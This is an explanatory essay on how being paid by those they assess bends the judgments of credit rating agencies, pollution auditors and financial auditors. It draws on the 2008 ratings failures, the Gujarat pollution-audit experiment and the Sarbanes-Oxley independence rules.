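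### What the SEC's staff found

In July 2008 the SEC (2008) published the results of a ten-month staff examination of Moody's, S&P and Fitch. None of the three had comprehensive written procedures for rating mortgage securities and CDOs. They did not always record why they departed from their models, and they seemed to monitor existing ratings less carefully than they assigned new ones. The staff also found that the agencies had not always managed conflicts of interest properly.

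The report quoted damaging emails. An analyst wrote in April 2007 that her firm's method missed more than half of one deal's risk, but that the deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC faults credit-rating companies*. *SEC hits out at agencies over RMBS* quotes another message, whose writer hoped everyone would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters".

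S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told Congress in October 2008 that SEC staff had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. This seemed correct to Griffin and Tang at the time, because the evidence was mainly a few embarrassing messages out of more than two million. An analyst's joke may show that staff were overworked or cynical without showing that anyone changed a rating for money. S&P and Moody's later acknowledged facts that are harder to dismiss.

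### What S&P acknowledged

S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. S&P did not have to admit wrongdoing, PBS noted, but it accepted the statement of facts in the Justice Department's *Annex 1*. S&P had promised in its published code that an issuer's fee would play no part in its analysis.

In 2004 S&P was updating the model it used for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The head of its CDO group resisted changes that a senior analyst proposed because he believed they would reduce S&P's market share. He also designed a table of default rates and had staff test it with customers, partly for business reasons, though S&P did not adopt it. In July 2005 one investment bank complained that the new model would cause S&P to lose deals on certain pools of lower-rated assets. S&P then slowed the model's release.

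In November 2006 the head of the S&P group that monitored existing ratings of mortgage securities sent executives a spreadsheet named "Subprime_Trouble". It showed that in more than half of the subprime deals S&P had rated that year, seriously overdue loans already equaled at least a quarter of the cushion protecting the lowest rated tranche. On February 7, 2007, her staff recommended a public warning on tranches from about 30 deals. Five days later a committee that included people who rated new deals decided to issue warnings on only 11. She wrote that she was "fine with where we are", but several colleagues recalled her complaining regularly that executives stopped her from downgrading because they feared for the business.

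S&P first announced large-scale action on July 10, when it put 612 classes of subprime securities under review. From February until then, it kept rating CDOs backed largely by such securities without adjusting its criteria for the downgrades its own analysts expected. This conduct is the clearest sign that commercial pressure affected S&P's ratings, but it cannot explain the ratings S&P gave from 2004 to 2006, when its staff had much less reason to expect a collapse.

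### What Moody's acknowledged

Moody's settled in January 2017 for almost $864 million. The company stressed in *Moody's Reaches Settlement with U.S. Department of Justice* (2017) that the agreement contained no finding that it had broken the law. But in the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, Moody's acknowledged that for years it had given some securities its top grade, Aaa, under a looser standard than the one it published.

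Moody's had a table of the largest expected loss that each grade allowed. Over ten years, the limit was 0.0055% for Aaa and 0.055% for Aa1, the next grade down. In March 2004 an internal memo warned that with its current Aaa standard Moody's might be unable to compete for synthetic CDOs, which use derivatives in place of actual bonds. The following month a committee allowed analysts rating some of these deals to use the geometric mean of the two limits:

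√(0.0055% × 0.055%) ≈ 0.0174%

For a $100 million tranche, the largest expected loss allowed for an Aaa rating rose from $5,500 to about $17,400. By 2005 Moody's was allowing the same standard for CDOs that held actual bonds and loans. In 2006 it let its structured finance groups use the ordinary average of the two limits instead of the geometric mean, which would raise the figure to $30,250. Moody's did not announce these decisions to the market, although many of the banks that arranged CDOs knew about the geometric mean.

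Moody's had an argument for the change. The committee thought the Aaa limit was far stricter than the default record of corporate bonds justified, and stricter than the limits for other grades. This may be right, but it does not explain why Moody's kept quiet. The effect was also fairly small. When Moody's removed the geometric mean from its software in 2010, it described the results as stricter by about half a step on the rating scale.

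Competition also came up when Moody's revised its assumptions about how often assets default together. In March 2004 an analyst who had consulted banks warned that Moody's would rate none of their synthetic deals unless it required cushions comparable to S&P's. The next year CDO managers noted that the new assumptions had apparently made Moody's more competitive. In Moody's tests, however, the new approach had been more lenient on two CDOs of mortgage securities, about the same on a more varied pool, and stricter on a CDO made of other CDOs.

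Managing directors had targets for both market share and the quality of ratings. One of them wrote in October 2007 that the firm mostly left managing directors like him to solve "the dilemma". Andersen had done something similar when it made Waste Management's lead auditor the marketing director of its Chicago office.

### Could the models simply have been wrong?

The agencies' main defense was that hardly anyone had expected such a collapse in housing. Weill (2010), in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill*, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that in early 2007 Moody's believed the mortgage securities it had rated were well enough protected. If the agencies sincerely believed this, their ratings could have failed even without pressure from clients for better grades.

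CDO ratings were especially sensitive to mistakes. A simple CDO might hold 100 equal tranches of mortgage securities, each of which either pays in full or loses everything. If its senior tranche has a cushion of 20, that tranche loses money only when more than 20 of the 100 fail.

| Chance that each of the 100 fails | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
|---|---|
| 10%, independently of the others | 0.08% |
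| 15%, independently of the others | about 7% |
| 37% in a housing slump and 7% otherwise, with a one in ten chance of a slump | about 10% |

An agency that puts the chance of failure at 10% when it is really 15% will think the senior tranche far safer than it is. In the last row, the average chance of failure is still 10%, but failures tend to occur together. An agency that gets the average right but assumes failures are independent will underestimate the senior tranche's risk by a factor of more than 100.

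The securities in CDOs failed together. Many CDOs held the riskier tranches of mortgage securities, which had little protection against losses and depended on the same national housing market. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that such securities were highly correlated, contrary to the assumptions in the models. The agencies also had little data on how subprime borrowers would behave when house prices fell.

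Other people with money or authority at stake made the same mistake. The chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary both said in the summer of 2007 that the trouble in subprime mortgages would be contained. Merrill Lynch, one of the largest arrangers of CDOs, held billions of dollars in supposedly very safe mortgage securities, to the surprise of its own top managers. A bank that knew the ratings were false is unlikely to have kept so much. The employees who negotiated the ratings may have known more than the managers, but they were probably not all hiding it from their own firm.

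The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission rejected the idea that "computer models gone haywire" caused the crisis. People choose a model's assumptions and decide when to replace it. S&P slowed a new model after a bank objected, and Moody's managers discussed new assumptions in terms of the deals they would win. A bad model may therefore begin as an honest mistake and survive because correcting it would lose the agency money. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, blamed several causes in *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) and listed the SEC's lack of oversight first.

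### Overriding the model

If the models were the only problem, the ratings should have matched the models' results. Griffin and Tang (2012) tested this on 916 CDOs by comparing the share of each CDO that the agency rated AAA with the share that the agency's main model supported. In a 2009 draft of the study, the average difference was 12.1 percentage points, and 84% of the adjustments were upward. On a $500 million CDO, 12.1 points is about $60 million of extra AAA securities.

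The adjustments were largest for the CDOs where the model supported the smallest share. The draft divides the CDOs into five equal groups by that share.

| | AAA share under the model | Adjustment | AAA share the agency approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least favorable fifth | 42.6% | +26.8 points | 69.4% |
| Most favorable fifth | about 85% | about zero | 85.3% |

Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by the experience of the CDO's manager, insurance or other protections that might justify a better grade. CDOs with large adjustments also suffered more severe downgrades than the others, though they should have held up at least as well if the analysts' judgment had been sound. This evidence weakens the defense an agency can reasonably offer, that a model leaves things out and analysts are paid to use judgment.

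Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the default standard that the agency had set for AA. Using the lower standard added 2.7 percentage points to the AAA share in the draft, less than the adjustments did. Given both problems, they concluded that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, eight notches lower.

This is strong evidence that the agency did not apply its own standards, but it does not show why. Analysts may have wanted to please the bank, or they may have believed that a normal CDO should be about three-quarters AAA and treated any lower figure from the model as a mistake. The sample also included CDOs backed by assets other than mortgages, and the evidence relies on downgrades, which the agency itself decided, rather than on investors' losses.

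### Shopping or matching the competition

If banks simply shopped among honest agencies, a security with only one rating should be riskier than a security with two, because a second agency may have refused to rate it AAA. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that structured securities rated by one agency were more likely to be downgraded than those rated by more. They were cautious about what this meant for the crisis because two or three agencies had rated most of the tranches in their sample. Their data also ended in January 2008, before much of the downgrading.

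Griffin and colleagues studied 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007 and found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P did worse than those rated by only one of the two. Yet investors had accepted lower yields on the tranches with both ratings, which suggests that they found a second opinion reassuring. Issuers also had limited room to shop for the more favorable rating. By value, 84.7% of the AAA tranches in CDOs that either agency rated had ratings from both. Where both rated a tranche and at least one gave it a AAA, both gave it a AAA in 96.3% of cases by value.

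This close agreement is surprising because the agencies' own assumptions differed widely. Griffin and colleagues obtained the inputs each agency used for 716 of the CDOs. On the same deal, the two agencies' estimates of how likely the assets were to default differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of how closely defaults were correlated differed by 57.2%. When Griffin and colleagues ran both sets of assumptions through one model, the size of the AAA tranche differed by 10.5%.

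The stricter agency apparently narrowed this gap by raising its own result. When Moody's assumptions supported a AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P added about 7% to its result. When S&P was more lenient by the same margin, Moody's added about 3.5%. Mark Froeba, a former Moody's employee, testified to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that while revenue was at stake, Moody's answer "could never be much better than its competitors' worst answers" (Froeba, 2010).

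Commercial pressure fits this pattern better than honest learning does. One agency might have treated the other's view as evidence about assets that are hard to assess, or both might have seen favorable information that their models left out, but in either case the adjustments should have made the ratings more accurate. Larger adjustments instead predicted more downgrades. When one agency had originally thought a CDO riskier than the other did, it also downgraded that CDO further later on, so its first assessment seems to have been more accurate. Griffin and colleagues warn that their estimates only approximate how the agencies influenced each other.

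Matching and shopping are closely related, because an agency needs to match a competitor only if the bank can take its business elsewhere. But publishing every rating a bank has sought, the remedy for shopping, would do little about matching, because both agencies' AAA ratings were already public and only the reasoning behind them was hidden.

Becker and Milbourn's (2011) study of competition from Fitch supports the idea that agencies relax their standards under pressure. Fitch's market share grew more in some industries than in others, and where it rose, ratings from Moody's and S&P were higher and worse at predicting default. According to Griffin and colleagues, the study found inflation but no sign of shopping. However, it covered corporate bonds, and Fitch may have expanded fastest in industries that were changing for other reasons. The results make it more plausible that competition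 weakened mortgage ratings, but they do not measure by how much.

### Did the largest clients get better treatment?

If rating agencies gave in to clients to keep their business, they should have done so most for the issuers that brought them the most. He, Qian and Strahan (2012) compared mortgage securities from large and small issuers. According to a summary by Griffin and colleagues, large issuers received more favorable ratings, and their securities later performed worse. Investors demanded higher yields on these securities from the start, so they were at least partly aware of the extra risk.

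This partly supports Mandel's claim that investors charge issuers for inflated ratings. Investors could see when a large bank had issued a security and treat its AAA rating with some suspicion, but not how far an agency had departed from its own model. Griffin and colleagues found that the yields on new CDOs did not reflect these departures. Large issuers may also have sold riskier loans that the agencies misjudged in good faith, although that would not explain why investors noticed the risk when the agencies did not.

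### How much each explanation can carry

Shopping among honest agencies is probably the weakest explanation, at least for CDOs. Only about 15% of the AAA securities in the sample, by value, lacked a rating from one of the two largest agencies, and those tranches performed better than the rest. Banks may have dropped Fitch from some deals, or abandoned deals that neither large agency would approve, but this could not explain why so many bad securities had two top ratings.

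Deliberate or half-conscious leniency can explain much more of the failure of CDOs. A fall from AAA to the highest junk grade is ten notches, and Moody's looser Aaa standard accounts for roughly half a notch of that. But if Griffin and Tang are right that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, the agency's departures from its own rules account for eight notches. This comparison is rough, because the average covers many kinds of CDO and their ratings fell by different amounts.

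CDOs were the smaller part of the market, however. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* reports that from 2000 to 2007 Moody's rated $736 billion of CDOs and $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities. No comparable study shows analysts overriding their models on such a scale for mortgage-backed securities. The failure of those ratings was probably due mostly to bad assumptions about house prices and borrowers, which would have produced too many AAA ratings even at an agency with no interest in pleasing its clients. Commercial pressure still made the failure worse by giving the agencies a reason not to look for their mistakes and, at S&P in 2007, a reason to delay acting on them.

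The reputation argument is weak here. Moody's and S&P had among the most valuable names in finance, and both stood to lose them. Yet Kolchinsky (2010) testified that only an "amorphous" idea of reputational risk weighed against billions in revenue. The legal penalty came late. Moody's agreed to pay $864 million in 2017, when many of the managers who had approved the ratings had already left. At an interest rate of 8%, that sum was worth only about $400 million in 2007.

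It is harder to say how much issuer payment was to blame. Issuers paid Moody's, S&P and Fitch throughout these years, so comparing the three agencies cannot show whether an agency paid by investors would have refused more often.

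## Does changing who pays change the verdict?

Testing whether the source of the fee changes the verdict requires changing how an evaluator is paid and then checking its verdicts against the truth. Four economists did this with auditors who measure factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their experiment is the best evidence, though it changed several things besides who paid the auditors. The evidence on credit ratings is weaker because the agencies themselves chose when to change whom they charged.

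### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The court barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

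Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. They first describe signs that the existing system was failing. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but the measurements and visits for a typical textile mill cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings. Auditors had reputations, but a plant that wanted a favorable report would prefer an auditor known for leniency.

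The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile mills, around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, switched to a new system with four changes.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
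4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants without warning the auditors. About 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit.

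The readings for airborne particles suggest that auditors were inventing numbers. Under the old system, they reported 7% of plants as above the limit, while the rechecks found 59% above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where a made-up reading would pass without looking suspiciously low. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

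| | Auditors' readings | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. However, the particle readings still bunched below the limit more than they should have.

Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings. Nearly all of the reduction occurred at the dirtiest plants, which fits how the regulator behaved. It threatened to close a plant, or cut off its power, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A truthful report was therefore risky mainly for the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely high readings at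 plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were real.

### Which of the changes worked?

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show the effect of changing only the source of the fee. Duflo and colleagues doubt that any single change would have achieved much. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor on a higher fee could keep the extra money or take a bribe from the plant. Rechecks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because lenient auditors would still win business. An assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the cost of measurement would have to skip some of it.

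Duflo and colleagues can rule out that the new system merely attracted more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm with itself over the two years, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system. The same firms reported truthfully at some plants and not at others, depending on the terms of the job.

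Two other results suggest that checking mattered apart from who paid the auditors. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy, the pollution they reported under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. At plants still under the old system, which chose and paid their own auditors, auditors seemed to report more accurately after the colleges had rechecked one of their clients. Neither result comes from a randomized comparison, and Duflo and colleagues call the second tentative.

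Rechecks are powerful because they raise the chance of exposure, p in G < p × L. If the colleges repeat each set of readings with a 20% probability, an auditor who falsifies ten sets has an 89% chance of having at least one repeated. Few financial auditors have their work repeated nearly that often.

The comparison with finance has limits. A second visit can show within days whether a pollution reading was roughly right, whereas a credit rating is a forecast whose errors may not show for years. The Gujarat auditors also seem to have known their figures were false, so the experiment shows that better incentives can reduce deliberate misreporting, but it is weaker evidence about the unconscious bias that Bazerman and Loewenstein described. In the laboratory studies by Moore and colleagues, advisers on a flat fee still favored their clients.

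Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence in a companion study that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. Some plants apparently wanted a credible audit, but clearly too few to keep auditors in general honest.

### Did Gujarat keep the reform?

The regulator kept much of the study's design. According to 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study, the regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015. The new scheme assigned auditors at random, set their fee in advance and had academic auditors recheck their work. 3ie does not list the bonus for accuracy among the changes.

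Plants also went back to paying for audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment, explains that plants pay a fixed fee and software picks the auditor, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can influence the match. Gujarat gave up free audits but kept the rule that a plant cannot choose its auditor or bargain over the fee. This is sensible if the power to hire and fire does more harm than the payment itself. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* reported in April 2020 that the board would again assign auditors at random for the coming year.

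The reform has not made the audits fully reliable. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), who examines government spending and performance, reviewed audit reports from 26 plants for 2017–18 and 2018–19. CAG of India's *Other important issues* records mismatches between the auditors' air readings and the figures from the board's inspections and from continuous monitors. Only six of the reports calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. The reports were also not public. The CAG concluded that the scheme's purpose had been "defeated".

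The verdict is troubling, but it does not show that the experiment's results had faded. The review included power stations, refineries and cement works, whereas the experiment covered small and medium-sized plants. Some of the review's criticisms concern calculations the board had never asked auditors to make. The state government replied that its limits apply to the concentration of a pollutant, not to the total amount.

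The board's ability to act on the reports may be a bigger problem. CAG of India found that the number of permits the board had granted under three environmental laws rose from 9,251 in 2007–08 to 30,964 in 2019–20, while the number of samples it analyzed rose only from 19,567 to 24,542, so samples per permit fell from about 2.1 to 0.8. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's posts. Plants in the experiment cut their pollution because they expected a truthful report to have consequences, and consequences are less likely when the regulator has too few staff.

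India's national government has since adopted random assignment too, through its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025, which create a register of licensed auditors and assign projects to them at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary by two law students, criticizes the rules for letting a government official's report override the auditor's whenever the two conflict, and for not requiring anyone to publish the audits. In June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, was promoting mandatory outside audits as a way to ensure industries follow environmental standards, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

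### Standard & Poor's changes its customers

Credit ratings offer a natural experiment, because from late 1970 until July 1974 companies paid Moody's while investors paid S&P, and both agencies rated many of the same bonds.

Jiang and colleagues compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's for the same bond. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy alone could not explain this, since it should have raised Moody's ratings as well.

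The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The rise lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. One would expect this pattern if S&P wanted to please its new customers.

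But a higher rating may also be more accurate. An issuer that has hired an agency may show it budgets and plans that investors never see. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the switches by Moody's and S&P and supports this explanation. When an agency paid by issuers gave a more favorable rating than an agency paid by investors, the company tended to be more profitable later. Ratings paid for by issuers also became relatively more accurate and timely in predicting default.

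Both studies find that ratings rose, but they differ on whether the higher ratings were deserved. Looking at which bonds gained does not settle this, because private information could be most useful for weaker companies, which also most want a better rating, and a larger fee might pay for more careful work. Evidence on defaults is more relevant because it tests whether the ratings were right, and it favors the later study. However, few American companies defaulted on bonds in most years of the 1970s, so this evidence rests on few cases.

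More recent evidence from India makes the innocent explanation look less general. Baghai and Becker (2017), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, studied issuers that bought other services from a rating agency, much as Enron bought consulting from Andersen. Agencies that sold these services rated the issuers higher than agencies that didn't. The issuers also defaulted more often, though they should have deserved their higher ratings if the closer relationship had simply given the agencies better information. Both the higher ratings and the higher default rates grew with the amount the issuers paid for the other services.

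Charging issuers may have improved ratings in the 1970s, when fees were modest and the agencies had just gained access to better information, but made them worse later, when some clients brought in far more money. The 1974 study measured an effect of a fifth of a grade on ordinary corporate bonds, far less than the eight notches by which Griffin and Tang thought the average AAA tranche of a CDO was overrated.

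### Agencies paid by investors

A few agencies still charge investors. Studies generally find that they give warning sooner, though the comparison is difficult because they differ from issuer-paid agencies in other ways too. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which sells subscriptions to investors. Moody's was slower to identify companies at risk of default, but its ratings were more stable.

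Stable ratings have some value to funds that must sell bonds after a downgrade. Rapid Ratings also relied on a statistical model of companies' accounts, while Moody's used analysts and committees, so some of the difference in speed could come from the method.

A better test is whether the gap between the agencies' ratings grows when more money is at stake. As Duflo and colleagues report, Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business to lose. A difference in method alone would not obviously produce this result.

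An investor-paid agency can also change how its rivals behave. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to its credit risk after Egan-Jones, a small American agency paid by investors, began to cover that company. Becker and Milbourn had found the opposite effect when S&P and Moody's faced competition from Fitch, which also charged issuers.

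The contrast makes sense if the two rivals competed for different customers. An issuer can use a generous rating from Fitch to put pressure on S&P. It cannot hire Egan-Jones to do the same, and a low grade from Egan-Jones makes a generous one from S&P look suspicious. This resembles the rechecks in Gujarat, where a second opinion that the client did not control made auditors report more honestly. But Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and may have picked those that investors were already watching closely, in which case S&P might have become more careful anyway.

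### What investors want from a rating

Investors who pay for ratings also have their own interests. An investor who owns a company's bonds has a "long" position and gains if their price rises, so they would welcome a higher rating. An investor with a "short" position has bet that the price will fall and would prefer a downgrade.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment by Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li that tested whether a client's position in a company affects the company's rating. Graduate business students played analysts. Each saw a rating model's output for two companies, one fairly safe and one riskier, and learned whether an important client of the agency was long or short. The students gave higher ratings when the client was long and lower ones when the client was short. The bias was smaller if the company's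 other investors were sophisticated, perhaps because the students expected such investors to notice a slanted rating.

Students may be easier to sway than experienced analysts, who also have careers and methods to defend. But the conflict has also arisen at a real agency. In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for misstatements in its application to register as a nationally recognized rating agency. The firm had said it did not know whether its subscribers were long or short, but its staff knew some clients' positions, and in at least three cases someone passed this information to Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst. The agency could have used this information to favor clients, though this does not prove that it did.

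Pressure from investors should still be less consistent than pressure from issuers. Every issuer wants a high rating, whereas an agency with hundreds of subscribers will probably have some who want a bond rated higher and some who want it rated lower. Investor pressure is most dangerous when one subscriber provides much of the agency's income, or when most subscribers want the same thing.

Regulation can give most investors a reason to want high ratings. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, points out that banks and insurers have wanted them because the rules let them hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Fund managers limited to investment-grade bonds also benefit when an agency overrates a risky bond, since they can then buy it and earn the higher interest. If these investors paid the agency, it could have much the same reason to rate bonds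 generously as it does now.

China began a trial of investor-paid ratings in 2025. Its design will matter as much as the change of payer. If most subscribers are institutions whose rules reward high ratings, charging investors instead of issuers may change little. The clearest comparison would come from bonds that also have an issuer-paid rating, as in the United States between 1970 and 1974.

### Would better incentives be enough?

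Lucas also doubts that the agencies would rate accurately even if no one pressed them to be lenient. To test this, he examined S&P's ratings of subprime mortgage securities from July 2007 to June 2009. Sales of new subprime bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to $27 billion in the second half of 2007, and then to almost nothing, so S&P had no new subprime fees to win by keeping its old ratings high.

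S&P was still slow to cut its ratings. In April 2008, UBS analysts predicted that 292 of 400 bonds in a widely followed set of indices would lose at least some principal. S&P rated a third of those 292 bonds investment grade, including 24 still rated AAA. In July, the analysts named 257 bonds that they expected to lose everything, and all of them eventually did. S&P rated 39 of these investment grade at the time of the forecast.

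Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts simply lacked skill. He argues that issuers' fees and regulators' use of ratings had let the agency make money for decades without being good at judging credit, so it lost the ability. He adds that Fitch, which issuers also paid, gave subprime bonds the lowest and most accurate ratings, though even these were too high. Payment by issuers cannot explain that difference.

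The delay is well documented, but it may have explanations other than incompetence. The banks that had sold subprime securities still bought ratings for other products. A downgrade also amounted to an admission that the original rating had been wrong, much as a correction in the second year of an audit casts doubt on the first year's opinion. S&P might have feared lawsuits, or the forced sales that downgrades would set off. Lucas also relies partly on his own UBS research, so he was comparing S&P with forecasters who turned out to be unusually accurate. His evidence shows that the end of new subprime fees did not produce accurate ratings within two years, but it does not rule out other commercial reasons for the delay.

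Even so, his argument exposes a weakness in proposals that deal only with incentives, such as a US plan for a public board to assign agencies to deals. Like an agency paid in advance, an assigned agency may have little reason to do careful work unless its next assignment depends on accuracy. In Gujarat the regulator could have engineering colleges repeat the auditors' measurements, and the researchers paid auditors more for accurate ones. A rating board would have to wait for defaults, or judge an agency's reasoning before anyone knew the outcome.

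Lucas would instead require agencies to balance their income from issuers with income from selling credit research to investors. Investors would have little reason to buy poor research, so the agencies would have to improve their analysis, and he expects the improvement to carry over to their ratings. This seems more plausible now that US regulators rely on ratings less than they did before 2008, since investors have less need for a high grade regardless of its accuracy. But an agency could keep its sharpest judgments for the research it sells and leave its published ratings as generous as before.

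## The independence rules for auditors after 2002 and their effects

Gujarat's regulator took the choice of auditor away from the plants, which American law has never done. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, let audited companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. It changed who inside the company makes that choice, limited the other services an auditor can sell to the company, and created the PCAOB to inspect audits. The SEC wrote most of the detailed independence rules in 2003.

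### The pressures behind the rules

An audit committee, rather than managers, must now choose a listed company's auditor. The committee's members must be directors who take no fees from the company beyond their pay as directors. The committee also sets the auditor's pay and settles disputes between the auditor and managers. Enron had an audit committee, but the company paid one of its members, John Wakeham, $6,000 a month for consulting.

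It is less certain that audit committees took control of appointing and dismissing auditors in practice. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era*, interviewed 30 audit partners and managers, who found committees more active and better informed than before. Many still thought company management was a driving force in those decisions.

The Act also banned audit firms from selling many other services to companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. An auditor that has done such work may have to check its own figures, and the extra fees give it more to lose by refusing the client. If Andersen expected exposure over Enron to cost it 5% of its other business, refusing Enron would have made financial sense only when the chance of exposure was above 11%. With only the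 $25 million audit fee at stake, that threshold would have been 5.4%. The actual ban would have lowered it less, because it still allows tax work that the audit committee approves.

Under the SEC's rules, a firm also loses its independence if it pays an audit partner for selling other services to the partner's own audit client. Andersen had paid its lead auditor for Waste Management in much the same way.

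Other rules concern personal ties. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave the client's audit after five years and stay off it for five more. Members of the audit team must wait at least a year before taking a job overseeing the client's financial reporting. Waste Management kept hiring its finance chiefs from Andersen, its audit firm, so Andersen's auditors there could reasonably have seen the client as a future employer.

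Companies have had to disclose an auditor's dismissal since the 1970s. A company now has four business days to report the change, and must include any disagreement with the auditor from the previous two financial years, even one it settled to the auditor's satisfaction. A manager gains less by firing a strict auditor if investors will hear about the disagreement. But there is no disagreement to report if the auditor expected a dispute and never objected.

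PCAOB inspections replaced the reviews that audit firms used to carry out on one another. Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least once every three years. They review the working papers of selected audits and publish the serious deficiencies. This raises p, the chance of exposure in G < p × L, without a client having to collapse first.

The European Union went further, and since June 2016 it has generally required listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years. A member country can extend the limit to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or to 24 if it hires two firms to audit it jointly.

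A new partner at the same firm inherits its past opinions, and refusing to approve the accounts now might expose those opinions as wrong. Replacing the whole firm avoids this problem because the new firm has not approved any of the earlier accounts. In the earlier example of the $50 million client, a replacement firm with as much at stake would reduce its expected loss by the full $200 million if it refused in the second year, compared with $40 million for the original firm.

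A fixed term also makes the client less valuable to the auditor as the end approaches. At an interest rate of 8%, a client worth $50 million brings in about $4 million a year. In the final year the auditor has only that $4 million to lose, and the threshold falls from 2.5% to 0.2%. But the departing firm may hope to sell consulting to the company afterward, which gives it another reason to please the managers.

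### Consulting fees and leniency

Two studies published in 2002 reached opposite conclusions about non-audit fees. Both used figures that the SEC first required companies to disclose in 2001.

For *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson collected 3,074 proxy statements, the documents companies send shareholders before the annual meeting. They looked for two signs that managers had adjusted profits: earnings that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts, and large "discretionary accruals". These accruals are the part of profit that comes from accounting estimates and that a statistical model cannot explain by the company's business. Both signs were more common at companies that paid their auditors higher non-audit fees. Share prices fell slightly when companies disclosed such fees.

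In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam studied an actual refusal, the auditor's warning of doubt about a company's survival. Among 1,158 companies in financial distress, auditors with high non-audit fees were no less likely to give this warning. The researchers suggested that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed the fees.

The results can be reconciled if auditors respond to the chance of exposure. An auditor who fails to warn about a company that goes bankrupt eight months later is exposed almost at once, while a generous estimate of bad debts may never attract attention. Auditors could therefore be strict about warning that a company might fail and lenient about its estimates in the same year.

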